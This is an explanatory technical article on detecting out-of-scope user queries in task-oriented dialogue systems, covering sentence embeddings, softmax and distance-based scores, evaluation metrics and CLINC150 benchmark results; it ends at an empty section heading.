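# Out-of-distribution intent detection in task-oriented dialogue systems

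## What an out-of-distribution intent detector does and how it is scored

A task-oriented dialogue system, such as a bank's chat assistant or a voice assistant that sets alarms, carries out a fixed set of requests that people make in ordinary language. Each kind of request is an intent, such as "transfer money", and the component that matches a message to an intent is the intent classifier. Users seldom know exactly which intents the system supports, so some of their messages match none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) intent detection is the task of identifying those messages before the system acts on them. Many papers use the term "out-of-scope" (OOS) instead.

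Suppose a customer types "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" to a bank's assistant. The classifier picks "transfer money" and passes the message to code that extracts the accounts and amount and makes the transfer. Later the customer types "cancel the transfer I made this morning", but the bank never built a way to cancel transfers. A plain classifier cannot answer "none of these" because it is built on the assumption that every message belongs to a known intent, which *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) calls the closed-world hypothesis. So it returns the closest intent, quite possibly "transfer money" again, and the assistant starts to set up a second transfer. A system with a detector would instead use a fallback, such as saying that it cannot help, asking the customer to rephrase, or handing the conversation to a person. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification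 and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) adds that catching such queries also shows developers what to build next.

A message is in-scope if it matches an intent on the system's supported list and OOD if it doesn't, so the same sentence can be in-scope for one bank and OOD for another. OOD queries also differ in how far they fall from the list. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) give the example of a banking system. A request for an online TV show is far-OOD because it concerns a different subject, while a request for a banking service that the system lacks is near-OOD. (They abbreviate near-OOD as ID-OOS and far-OOD as OOD-OOS.) They created near-OOD test queries by removing some intents from a supported list and keeping similar ones, for example removing "bill due" but keeping "bill balance".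 A question about when the water bill is due then becomes near-OOD, and a system that confuses it with "bill balance" replies with the amount owed. The confidence scores of near-OOD queries were close to those of in-scope queries or overlapped with them, so no cut-off could separate the two groups cleanly.

### Sentences as lists of numbers

A detector must measure how closely a new message resembles its training examples. Shared words are a poor guide, since "I lost my card" and "the Visa has gone missing" have none in common. Most detectors therefore use sentence embeddings, which are lists of usually a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

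Good sentence embeddings require deliberate training, as Reimers and Gurevych (2019) found in *Sentence-BERT*. They started with BERT, a general-purpose language model that produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment, and averaged these vectors to get one for the sentence. Without further training, the resulting similarity scores had an average rank correlation of 54.8 (out of 100) with human judgements, below the 61.3 from averaging GloVe vectors, an older and much simpler set of word embeddings. They then trained the network on pairs of sentences. Two copies with shared weights each read one sentence, and the network used both embeddings to predict whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This raised the correlation to 74.9. Most current encoders use a related method called contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding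 Model* (2026) describes as pulling the embeddings of similar texts together and pushing those of dissimilar texts apart.

Embedding sentences separately is also faster than comparing them in pairs. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, the original BERT must process the two sentences of every pair together, which takes about 50 million runs and 65 hours on the hardware Reimers and Gurevych used. Embedding all 10,000 sentences once took about five seconds in total. A dialogue system can embed its training examples in advance and compute only one new embedding per message.

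The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. If each sentence had two numbers instead of hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0. Cosine is a convention. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders. The best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation when an encoder spread its embeddings evenly over many directions, as nearly all the contrastively trained ones did. The gain was 0.055 when the variation was concentrated in a few directions. Cosine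 is therefore a safe default for the sentence encoders that people deploy.

### Embed, score, compare with a threshold

Embedding-based detectors convert the message to an embedding, compute a single number from it (the OOD score), and flag the message as OOD if the score passes a threshold. They differ mostly in how they compute the score.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) describes a detector that uses MiniLM, a small off-the-shelf encoder, to turn each message into 384 numbers. During training, the detector sorts the examples of each intent into two clusters, because people phrase the same request in quite different ways, and records the centre of each cluster. Each centre gets a radius equal to the average distance of its examples plus λ times the standard deviation of those distances. To score a new message, the detector divides the message's distance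 from each centre by that centre's radius and takes the smallest ratio. A score above 1 means that the message lies outside every region, and the detector flags it. The threshold stays at 1, but λ determines how strict it is, since a larger λ widens every region and lets more messages in. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for one dataset and 1 for two others, using some OOD examples to choose these values.

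One family of scores is based on distance. *GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) lists two others. One uses the classifier's own probabilities, and the other involves running several versions of a classifier and taking disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar query.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score needs no extra machinery at all. An intent classifier ends by giving every supported intent a raw number z, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities:

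p(intent k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the probabilities the classifier assigns to the known intents, and it serves as the classifier's confidence in its best guess. If it falls below some cut-off, the system treats the query as out-of-distribution (OOD). Subtracting it from 1 gives an OOD score that rises with unfamiliarity. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and researchers still compare other methods against it.

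An obvious weakness of softmax confidence is that the probabilities sum to 1 over the supported intents, with nothing set aside for "something else", and the exponential exaggerates small leads. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top intent a probability of 67%, while 4, 1 and 0 give it 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that when almost any input to a very common type of neural network is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the confidence in some class approaches 100%. Far enough out, such a network is a linear function, so the gap between the top class and the rest grows without limit. The theorem applies only to inputs that can also grow without limit, which embeddings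 scaled to length one cannot, so it explains a tendency more than it predicts what a given chatbot will do.

For near-OOD queries, the problem has more to do with what the training task requires a classifier to learn. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an airplane. If the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier can be confident about it, however little it resembles either. Likewise, a classifier trained only to separate "bill balance" from "report fraud" doesn't have to learn the difference between "how much" and "when". Shared keywords are part of the problem, but probably not all of it. Zhang and colleagues hid the five words that confusable pairs of intents shared most often, and most of the confusions remained. One query about the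 due date of a water bill was still classified as "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84, even though "bill", "pay" and "due" were among the hidden words.

Li and colleagues further argue that low confidence means the classifier cannot determine which supported intent applies, which is different from determining that none does. For example, a customer who writes "there's a payment here I don't recognise" may be reporting fraud or asking for a list of transactions. The probability splits between these two supported intents, so the maximum drops and the detector may reject a query that the system supports.

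Confidence is still a useful score because OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than inputs the classifier gets right, even when both are high. Li and colleagues reject the approach in principle but grant that it remains highly competitive on image benchmarks. The score can't, however, be read as the literal probability that the classifier is right. Sali and Toraman built a basic production-style detector from a sentence encoder and a small classifier, and set it to reject queries with confidence below 0.9. On BANKING77, a public set of bank customers' questions, with half of the intents removed from the supported list, it caught 42.5% of the unsupported queries and gave the other 57.5% a confidence of 0.9 or more.

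### Counting the errors

The detector looks for OOD queries, so it is natural to call them the positive class. A true positive is an OOD query that the detector flags, and a false negative is one that it misses, like the cancelled transfer above. A false positive is an in-scope query that the detector flags by mistake, so a customer who asks for something the system can do is told that it can't. A true negative is an in-scope query that the detector lets pass, though the classifier may still assign it the wrong intent.

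The counts below are for a hypothetical detector tested on 1,000 OOD and 4,500 in-scope queries. These proportions match CLINC150, a public benchmark by Larson and colleagues that covers 150 intents.

| | Flagged as OOD | Accepted as in-scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD queries | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| In-scope queries | 225 (false positives) | 4,275 (true negatives) | 4,500 |
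| Total | 1,125 | 4,375 | 5,500 |

Recall is the share of OOD queries that the detector flags, or 900 / 1,000 = 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of in-scope queries that it flags, or 225 / 4,500 = 5%. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are OOD, or 900 / 1,125 = 80%. One refusal in five therefore goes to a customer whom the system could have served, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, because in-scope queries outnumber OOD ones by 4.5 to one. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it changes when the share of OOD queries among incoming messages changes.

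F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). In this example it is 84.7%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector can't score well by flagging every query, which gives perfect recall but only 18% precision. Plain accuracy can be high even for a detector that flags nothing, which would be right on 4,500 of the 5,500 queries, or 82%.

The imagined detector is close to a real one. On the full CLINC150 test set, a classifier in *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) that used maximum softmax probability as its score had a recall of 90.2%, a precision of 76.7% and an F1 of 82.9%. Those figures imply about 274 false positives. Xu and colleagues report an F1 of 63.7% for the same kind of score on CLINC150 with half of the intents left unsupported, against 92.0% for their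 own detector. Neither softmax F1 alone is enough to conclude much about softmax, because the underlying networks differ, the mix of OOD and in-scope queries differs, and each F1 is measured at a single threshold.

### Moving the threshold

The scores of OOD and in-scope queries overlap, so every threshold produces some errors of both kinds. Lowering the threshold on the OOD score makes the detector flag more queries, so recall and the false-positive rate rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls. The table shows the imagined detector at three thresholds, with the example above in the middle.

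| Threshold on the OOD score | OOD queries flagged | In-scope queries flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 45 | 70% | 1% | 94.0% | 80.2% |
| Middle | 900 | 225 | 90% | 5% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Low | 950 | 540 | 95% | 12% | 63.8% | 76.3% |

At the last step, the detector catches 50 more OOD queries but also rejects 315 more in-scope ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With a confidence score such as maximum softmax probability, the direction is reversed, so raising the cut-off flags more queries.

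The choice of threshold can change published results a great deal. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score over all intents, counting OOD as one more intent, and their BERT classifier reached 96.2% in-scope accuracy and 52.3% OOD recall. The 2020 classifier with 90.2% OOD recall used the threshold that maximised the unweighted sum of in-scope accuracy and OOD recall, and its in-scope accuracy was 92.9%. On the test set, it got roughly 150 more in-scope queries wrong and caught 379 more OOD queries. Some of the gap comes from a stronger network (RoBERTa, a successor to BERT), but the 2020 paper points to the tuning, since the validation set held 3,000 in-scope queries and only 100 OOD ones.

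Other measures are meant to avoid depending on one arbitrary threshold. FPR@95 is the false-positive rate when the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of OOD queries. For the imagined detector, it is 12% (bottom row).

AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves across its full range. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD query gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen in-scope query, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise still did well by this measure, because its confidence was lower for noise than for real digits in 90% of comparisons.

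AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel prefer it when one class is much rarer than the other, because AUROC doesn't reflect the number of false alarms from the larger class. However, the AUPR of a detector that guesses at random is about equal to the share of positives, so the baseline varies. At CLINC150's proportions, it is 18% if OOD is the positive class and 82% if in-scope is.

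### Papers that reverse the convention

Some papers treat in-scope queries as the positive class, which causes confusion because the choice affects AUPR. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) reports AUPR both ways. For a BERT classifier on CLINC150 that uses its confidence as the detection score, AUPR is 98.5% with in-scope queries as positive and 84.6% with OOD queries as positive. AUROC is 95.0% either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the score doesn't change which pairs of queries are ranked correctly.

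The meaning of FPR@95 depends on which class is treated as positive. Chen and Yu treat OOD as positive, so their FPR@95 is the chance that an in-scope query is flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD queries. Shen and colleagues treat in-scope as positive, so theirs is the chance that an OOD query is accepted as in-scope when the detector accepts 95% of in-scope queries, an error that counts as a false negative in the tables above. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (2022) uses the same definition as Shen and colleagues.

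Subtracting the reversed figure from 100% gives the OOD recall when the detector accepts 95% of in-scope queries, which is a false-positive rate of 5%. Shen and colleagues report 22.0% for the BERT classifier, so it catches 78% of OOD queries while refusing 5% of in-scope ones. On CLINC150's test set, that comes to 220 missed OOD queries and 225 wrongly refused in-scope queries. Misreading the 22% as the share of in-scope queries refused would put the wrong refusals at 990.

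## CLINC150 and its harder variants

Studies of OOD intent detection test mainly on CLINC150, so its design affects what most published scores mean. Larson and colleagues at the company Clinc released the dataset in 2019 without a name. Other researchers came up with "CLINC150", according to the dataset's web page.

At the time, public datasets for intent classification gave every query a supported intent, so researchers could not use them as they were to test whether a system refuses the right queries. To get unsupported queries, they borrowed some from an unrelated dataset or left some classes out of training. Larson and colleagues objected that such queries come from a few coherent classes that are very different from the supported ones, while real users have a rough idea of what an assistant does and ask for things that sound plausible. They also wanted a realistic number of intents,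 since Snips, one of the two datasets most similar to theirs, had seven.

### Collecting the queries

The intents came from a crowdsourcing task called scoping, in which workers wrote questions and commands on a given topic as they would phrase them to an artificial assistant. The researchers then sorted these queries by hand into 150 intents, 15 in each of ten domains: banking, credit cards, work, travel, cars and commuting, home, kitchen and dining, utility, small talk, and "meta" requests about the assistant itself, such as switching its language.

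Two more tasks supplied further examples of each intent. In the rephrase task, workers reworded a given sentence. In the scenario task, they responded to a situation, such as "pretend you need to book a flight, what would you say?" Each task paid 20 cents. Every intent has 150 queries (22,500 in all), with 100 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Larson and colleagues chose 100 training queries because a team with a limited budget could gather about that many.

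Some of the 1,200 OOD queries are mistakes by workers who tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. The others come from scoping and scenario tasks with prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and no prompt contributed more than four queries. Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for these prompts were OOD. The rest matched a supported intent, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check every query. Anyone who wants OOD training data for their own system has to repeat this check whenever the list of intents changes.

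Some of the OOD queries are quite close to the supported intents. "Create a contact labeled mom" is OOD, while "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in-scope. Others, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are not obviously similar to any supported intent. Larson and colleagues put 100 OOD queries in the training set, 100 in the validation set and the remaining 1,000 in the test set.

CLINC150 keeps all of a worker's in-scope queries in the same split. One person's paraphrases tend to resemble each other, so a classifier trained on some of them would have an unrealistic advantage when tested on the others. OOD queries written for the same prompt also stay in one split. All the queries are in English, and each makes a single request. They were lower-cased and stripped of punctuation at the end of sentences, and duplicates were replaced. The queries are cleaner than real traffic, and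 the workers were imagining needs that they mostly didn't have, which is one reason to check scores against real users' messages, such as those in the HINT3 dataset.

### Three ways to let a classifier refuse

Larson and colleagues tried three baselines. The first adds a 151st intent called "out-of-scope" and trains the classifier on it like any other. This is easy to do, but unlike the examples of "transfer money", which all express the same request, the OOD examples have nothing in common except that they match no supported intent, and 100 of them can't cover everything else a person might ask.

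The second baseline is a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. It needs no OOD queries for training, though Larson and colleagues used the 100 in the validation set to choose the threshold.

The third approach first uses a binary classifier to decide whether a query is in-scope, then passes those judged in-scope to a classifier with the 150 intents. The binary classifier's training data is imbalanced, with 15,000 in-scope queries and, even in an enlarged version, only 250 OOD ones. To reduce the imbalance, Larson and colleagues either cut the in-scope set to 1,000 queries or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the OOD set.

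They ran these baselines on seven classifiers, including two platforms for building chatbots (Google's DialogFlow and the open-source Rasa), BERT, and a small neural network that takes precomputed sentence embeddings as input. They also made three variants of the training data. "Small" has 50 queries per intent instead of 100, "Imbalanced" has between 25 and 100, and "OOS+" has 250 OOD training queries instead of 100.

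### The results in 2019

The table gives a selection of the scores.

| Baseline | Classifier | OOD training queries | In-scope accuracy | OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | BERT | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | Network on sentence embeddings | 100 | 93.5% | 47.4% |
| Extra class | BERT | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Extra class | Rasa | 250 | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Threshold | BERT | 0 | 96.2% | 52.3% |
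| Threshold | Network on sentence embeddings | 0 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| Binary, fewer in-scope queries | BERT | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Binary, Wikipedia sentences | BERT | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

BERT classified in-scope queries most accurately by a clear margin, but with an extra class for OOD queries it recalled only 40.3% of the 1,000 OOD queries. Rasa had the highest OOD recall in the study, 66.0%, but misclassified roughly three times as many in-scope queries as BERT. High in-scope accuracy evidently doesn't make a classifier good at detecting queries that fit none of the intents.

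The extra class probably performs poorly in part because it is so rare in training. Only 100 of the 15,100 training queries are OOD, or one in 151, compared with nearly one in five test queries. Larson and colleagues found that OOD recall mostly rose when they removed in-scope training data and kept the OOD data unchanged. On the Small variant, recall rose from 9.7% to 23.2% for FastText, a simple word-based classifier, but only from 40.3% to 40.9% for BERT. BERT's recall rose by 19 points when the number of OOD training queries increased from 100 to 250.

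Thresholds helped most classifiers on the full dataset but gave erratic results with less data. Rasa's recall fell from 31.2% to 1.0% on the Small variant and to zero on the Imbalanced one. BERT was more consistent, with recall of 58.9% on Small and 52.8% on Imbalanced.

The Wikipedia sentences raised recall for the three weaker classifiers that used them and lowered it for the two stronger ones. For the network that used sentence embeddings, recall fell from 52.8% to 32.4%. A plausible reason is that a capable classifier can tell encyclopedia sentences from requests to an assistant by style alone, without learning much about which requests are unsupported.

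Larson and colleagues did not report OOD precision, because they considered a missed OOD query worse than a needless fallback. In-scope accuracy still gives a lower bound on precision. BERT with an extra class and 100 OOD training queries misclassified about 140 of the 4,500 in-scope test queries. If all of those errors were false rejections, its 403 correct OOD flags would give a precision of 74%. The same calculation gives 62% for Rasa's best result. The true figures could be much higher.

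### Two tests with the same name

Later papers report "CLINC150" scores from two different tests. One is the test Larson and colleagues designed, in which the system supports all 150 intents and the OOD queries are the 1,000 in the dataset's own test set.

Another way to test on CLINC150 is to hide some of its intents during training. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe this setup in detail in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, following a 2019 paper by Lin and Xu. They pick 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents at random as known and train only on those. In the test, every query from the remaining intents counts as OOD. They also move all 1,200 of the dataset's own OOD queries into the test set and average the results over ten runs.

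The share of test queries that are OOD, called prevalence, differs greatly between the two tests, and F1 depends heavily on it. In the table below, one column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every query. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that always catches 90% of OOD queries and wrongly flags 5% of in-scope ones, like the hypothetical detector in the earlier examples.

| Test | In-scope queries | OOD queries | Prevalence | F1 if everything is flagged | F1 at 90% recall and 5% false positives |
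|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own OOD queries | 4,500 | 1,000 | 18% | 30.8% | 84.7% |
| 75% of intents known | 3,360 | 2,340 | 41% | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| 50% of intents known | 2,250 | 3,450 | 61% | 75.4% | 93.1% |
| 25% of intents known | 1,140 | 4,560 | 80% | 88.9% | 94.1% |

The same detector's F1 is more than nine points higher in the bottom row than in the top row, even though the detector itself is no better. With 25% of intents known, a system that rejects every query has an F1 of 88.9%.

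The OOD queries also differ in kind, so correcting for prevalence would not make the scores comparable. With 25% of intents known, about three quarters of the OOD queries come from the 112 hidden intents, with 30 queries for each. Larson and colleagues wanted to avoid coherent classes like these. But a hidden intent often has supported neighbours in its own domain, which can make it harder to detect than a question about sports teams. The number of known intents matters too, since a system with 38 intents has fewer classes to which it could wrongly assign an OOD query than one with 150. The test with hidden intents also allows no real OOD queries in training, while the original supplies 100.

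### Scores on the dataset's own OOD queries

Accuracy on the in-scope queries has little room to improve. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) combined four classifiers and classified 4,411 of the 4,500 queries correctly, or 98.0%, about one percentage point more than BERT in 2019.

OOD recall depends much more on how the model is trained. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa with an extra class and 250 OOD queries. It reached 96.0% in-scope accuracy and 58.1% OOD recall, nearly the same as BERT trained the same way in 2019. They also report an F1 of 73.0%, which implies a precision of about 98%, with roughly a dozen of the 4,500 in-scope queries wrongly refused. A classifier trained this way seldom flags a query as OOD, but it is nearly always right when it does. BERT's precision was not reported in 2019 but may well have been similar.

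Rodrigues and Vas compared their RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, which got the list of intents in its prompt and no training examples. The language model reached 85.6% recall, 85.0% F1 and 89.2% in-scope accuracy. They conclude that it is far better at recognising unsupported queries. This is true in comparison with their RoBERTa, but the 2020 classifier with a well-chosen threshold beat the language model on recall and in-scope accuracy and came within about two points of its F1. Much of the gap that Rodrigues and Vas found therefore comes from using an extra class without a tuned threshold. *AutoIntent* (2025), which presents a tool for building text classifiers automatically, provides further evidence for this. The tool tunes its confidence thresholds, and it beat rival tools that treated OOD as one more class, though the tools also differ in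 other respects.

The system in *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) achieves a higher F1, although it was not designed as an OOD detector. A team of language-model agents read samples of the unlabelled test queries and drew up a list of categories. A cheaper model then assigned each query to a category or to "out of scope". It labelled 891 of the 1,000 OOD queries and 96 of the 4,500 in-scope queries "out of scope", which gives 89.1% recall, 90.3% precision and an F1 of 89.7%.

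Another run of the same system did worse. Many of the OOD queries were about trivia or household tips, and the agents made categories for them. The system then assigned 711 of the 1,000 OOD queries to ordinary categories, so recall was at most 29%. This was sensible given only the queries, because a trivia question is OOD only if the assistant has no trivia intent, and the agents had to write the list of intents themselves.

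Löwe and Silcock also read the cases where their system disagreed with the dataset and found that some of the dataset's labels were wrong. One query asking for today's weather forecast is labeled OOD, although weather is one of the 150 intents. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as PIN changes. Three queries about a lost school report card are labeled as reports of a lost bank card, presumably because a worker misread the prompt.

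These nine queries are under 0.2% of the test set, too few to affect any comparison so far, but they matter more as systems approach perfect accuracy. Song and colleagues' system made 89 errors on the in-scope queries, and a system that handled all eight mislabelled in-scope queries correctly would have eight errors counted against it. The test set may contain more mislabelled queries, since Löwe and Silcock were explaining their own system's mistakes and did not set out to audit the labels.

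Other disagreements are harder to call errors by either the system or the dataset. The dataset assigns "how can i unfreeze my bank account" to an intent about blocked accounts. The system had described that intent as asking *why* an account is blocked, so it rejected the query. "What is the cashback rate for my credit card" is officially OOD, but the system classified it as a question about the rewards balance. In both cases, the correct label depends on exactly how broad the intent is, which a name like "rewards balance" doesn't specify.

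### Scores with hidden intents

The next table gives OOD F1 for several detectors when some intents are hidden. Recent papers compare their results with the softmax and DA-ADB figures. DA-ADB is a 2023 method that learns a boundary around each known intent.

| Detector | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 88.9% | 75.4% | 58.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.3% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
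| Synthetic outliers (2021) | 92.4% | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| DA-ADB (2023) | 93.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| DROID (2025) | 98.6% | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| Multi-cluster boundaries (2026) | 95.0% | 92.0% | 87.1% |

The 2021 row shows Zhan and colleagues' own method, which trains an extra class on artificial OOD examples. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores. It feeds the outputs of two sentence encoders into a small classifier and also trains that classifier on artificial OOD examples. The last row shows Xu and colleagues' detector with two clusters per intent.

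Every method except softmax does worse as the share of known intents rises. Xu and colleagues attribute this to crowding, since more known intents leave less room between them. Part of the drop occurs because fewer of the test queries are OOD, which alone lowers the score of the detector with fixed error rates in the earlier table from 94.1% to 91.3%. The real detectors drop by six to eight points, so crowding probably contributes too.

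Small differences between rows mean little, because papers report different scores for the same method. Rashwan and colleagues report 84.3% at 50% known and 79.6% at 75% for the synthetic-outlier method, six or seven points below what its inventors reported. Softmax at 25% known scores 73.2% in Zhan and colleagues' paper but 59.3% in the later ones. DROID leads DA-ADB by about five to seven points, which is no larger than these discrepancies.

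The two newest papers also ran the test differently. Xu and colleagues made their own split of the data, with 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing, while Rashwan and colleagues used the standard split. Yet the two papers' scores for six older methods match to two decimal places. Those scores almost certainly come from a shared source, which would mean that Xu and colleagues tested their new method on different queries from the older methods. Another difference is that Xu and colleagues tuned on OOD queries.

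Rashwan and colleagues adapted one of their two encoders to unlabelled text from the target domain, but they don't say whether that text included queries from the hidden intents. If it did, the encoder had already seen unlabelled examples of the intents that the test treats as unknown. DROID does classify the known intents well, with an average F1 of 93.2% on them when 75% of the intents are known. In the same setting, the full system from Xu and colleagues scores 66.3%, against 88.4% for DA-ADB. Xu and colleagues attribute their lower score to the small language models that classify queries after the detector.

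### OOD queries from the same domain

Researchers disagree somewhat about how many of CLINC150's own OOD queries are near-OOD. Larson and colleagues describe the queries as often similar in topic to in-scope ones. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found four about banking and none about credit cards. Both descriptions may be fair, since a fifth of the OOD queries would be near some domain if each of the ten domains had about two related queries per hundred. But a company building a banking assistant needs to know about near misses in banking, and four queries in a hundred provide little evidence about those.

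Zhang and colleagues built a near-OOD test from CLINC150's banking and credit card domains. In each domain they kept ten of the 15 intents and held out five that had close neighbours, such as "bill due". They built a larger version from BANKING77, keeping 50 intents and holding out 27 chosen at random. For comparison, they tested the same classifiers on CLINC150's own OOD queries, which are mostly far-OOD for a bank.

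They trained five BERT-like language models on five or ten examples per intent, with no OOD examples, and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. As with the 2020 classifier, they chose each threshold to maximise the sum of in-scope accuracy and OOD recall. RoBERTa did best overall, and the table shows its results with ten examples per intent. The paper doesn't include the last column, which is calculated from the recall, the precision and the size of each test set.

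| Supported intents | OOD queries | In-scope accuracy | OOD recall | OOD precision | In-scope queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (10) | Near | 76.6% | 86.4% | 72.7% | 23% |
| Banking (10) | Far | 89.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 9% |
| Credit cards (10) | Near | 81.0% | 83.9% | 75.8% | 19% |
| Credit cards (10) | Far | 87.5% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 12% |
| BANKING77 (50) | Near | 59.7% | 79.1% | 55.8% | 34% |
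| BANKING77 (50) | Far | 70.3% | 94.0% | 73.3% | 17% |

Near-OOD queries are harder on every measure, and detecting them also makes the system worse for in-scope users. To catch these queries in banking, the detector needs a stricter threshold, which raises the share of supported queries it rejects from 9% to 23%. These rejections account for almost all of the in-scope errors, so the classifier had usually picked the right intent for the queries the threshold rejected.

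Part of the fall in precision from 95.4% to 72.7% is due to OOD prevalence, which differs here too. The banking test has 350 near-OOD queries and 1,000 far-OOD ones against the same 500 in-scope queries. With 1,000 near-OOD queries and the same error rates, precision would be about 88%. The rise in false rejections doesn't depend on the mix, so it is the better measure of the difficulty.

More training data did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the available examples instead of ten per intent, its confidence in the near-OOD queries rose. The classifier had become more confident in general, including on queries that belonged to a held-out intent similar to those it was trained on. Starting from ToD-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on task-oriented dialogues, did not help either. Results also varied more between training runs for near-OOD queries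 than for far-OOD ones. RoBERTa's recall in banking had a standard deviation of 6.3 points for near-OOD queries and 1.0 for far-OOD ones, so a single run on a test like this is weak evidence for or against a method.

Hiding intents produces near-OOD queries with little effort, but only from intents already collected. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) used ChatGPT to write new queries. These queries, which they call hard negatives, share features with in-scope queries but match no supported intent. The researchers tested three standard classifiers on the five resulting datasets, and the classifiers missed hard negatives more often than ordinary OOD queries. Adding hard negatives to the training data improved detection of both kinds, whereas the Wikipedia sentences used in 2019 had lowered BERT's recall.

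## Bi-encoder detectors that measure distance from training examples

Softmax confidence can be high even for a query that resembles none of the supported intents. A distance-based detector instead compares the query with the training examples. In *BED*, Owen, Ahmed and Kumar (2023) tested eight versions of this approach against ten existing methods. They work at Yellow.ai, a company that builds chatbots for businesses.

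### Fine-tuning on pairs of utterances

Their encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, a version of the language model MPNet that had already been trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. It is a bi-encoder, meaning it embeds each sentence separately, as Sentence-BERT does.

Owen and colleagues fine-tuned this encoder on pairs of training utterances. If both utterances have the same intent, training pushes their cosine similarity up, and otherwise it pushes the similarity down. The standard loss for this purpose is

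loss = (y − cos(u, v))²

where y is 1 for a pair with the same intent and 0 for any other pair. Suppose "I lost my card" has a similarity of 0.6 to both "the Visa has gone missing" and "what's my card balance". The first pair contributes a loss of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the second (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36, so training moves the first pair together and the second apart. None of this requires OOD examples.

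After training, the detector compares each new query's embedding with the stored embeddings of all the training utterances and keeps the score of the closest one. With CLINC150, this means 15,000 comparisons per query, which takes much less computation than running the encoder.

### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

The simplest score is the query's cosine similarity to its nearest training utterance:

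s(q) = max over i of cos(q, x_i)

Here q is the query's embedding and x_i is the embedding of training utterance i. The detector flags the query if s(q) falls below a threshold.

Suppose the training vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. The query (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to the second, so its score is 0.96. The query (−0.6, 0.8) has similarities of −0.6 and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so its score is 0. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the first query and flag the second.

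Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and here the detector flags queries whose smallest distance is too large:

d(q) = min over i of ‖q − x_i‖

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(q, x). The two queries above are therefore 0.28 and 1.41 away from their nearest examples, and distance and cosine similarity always rank queries in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the embeddings have different lengths.

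Measuring the distance to the nearest training example suits intents that people phrase in very different ways, because the examples don't have to form a single group. But one bad example can make the detector accept many queries it should reject. If someone has labeled "I lost my report card" as a lost bank card query, the detector will accept most queries about school reports.

### Mahalanobis distance

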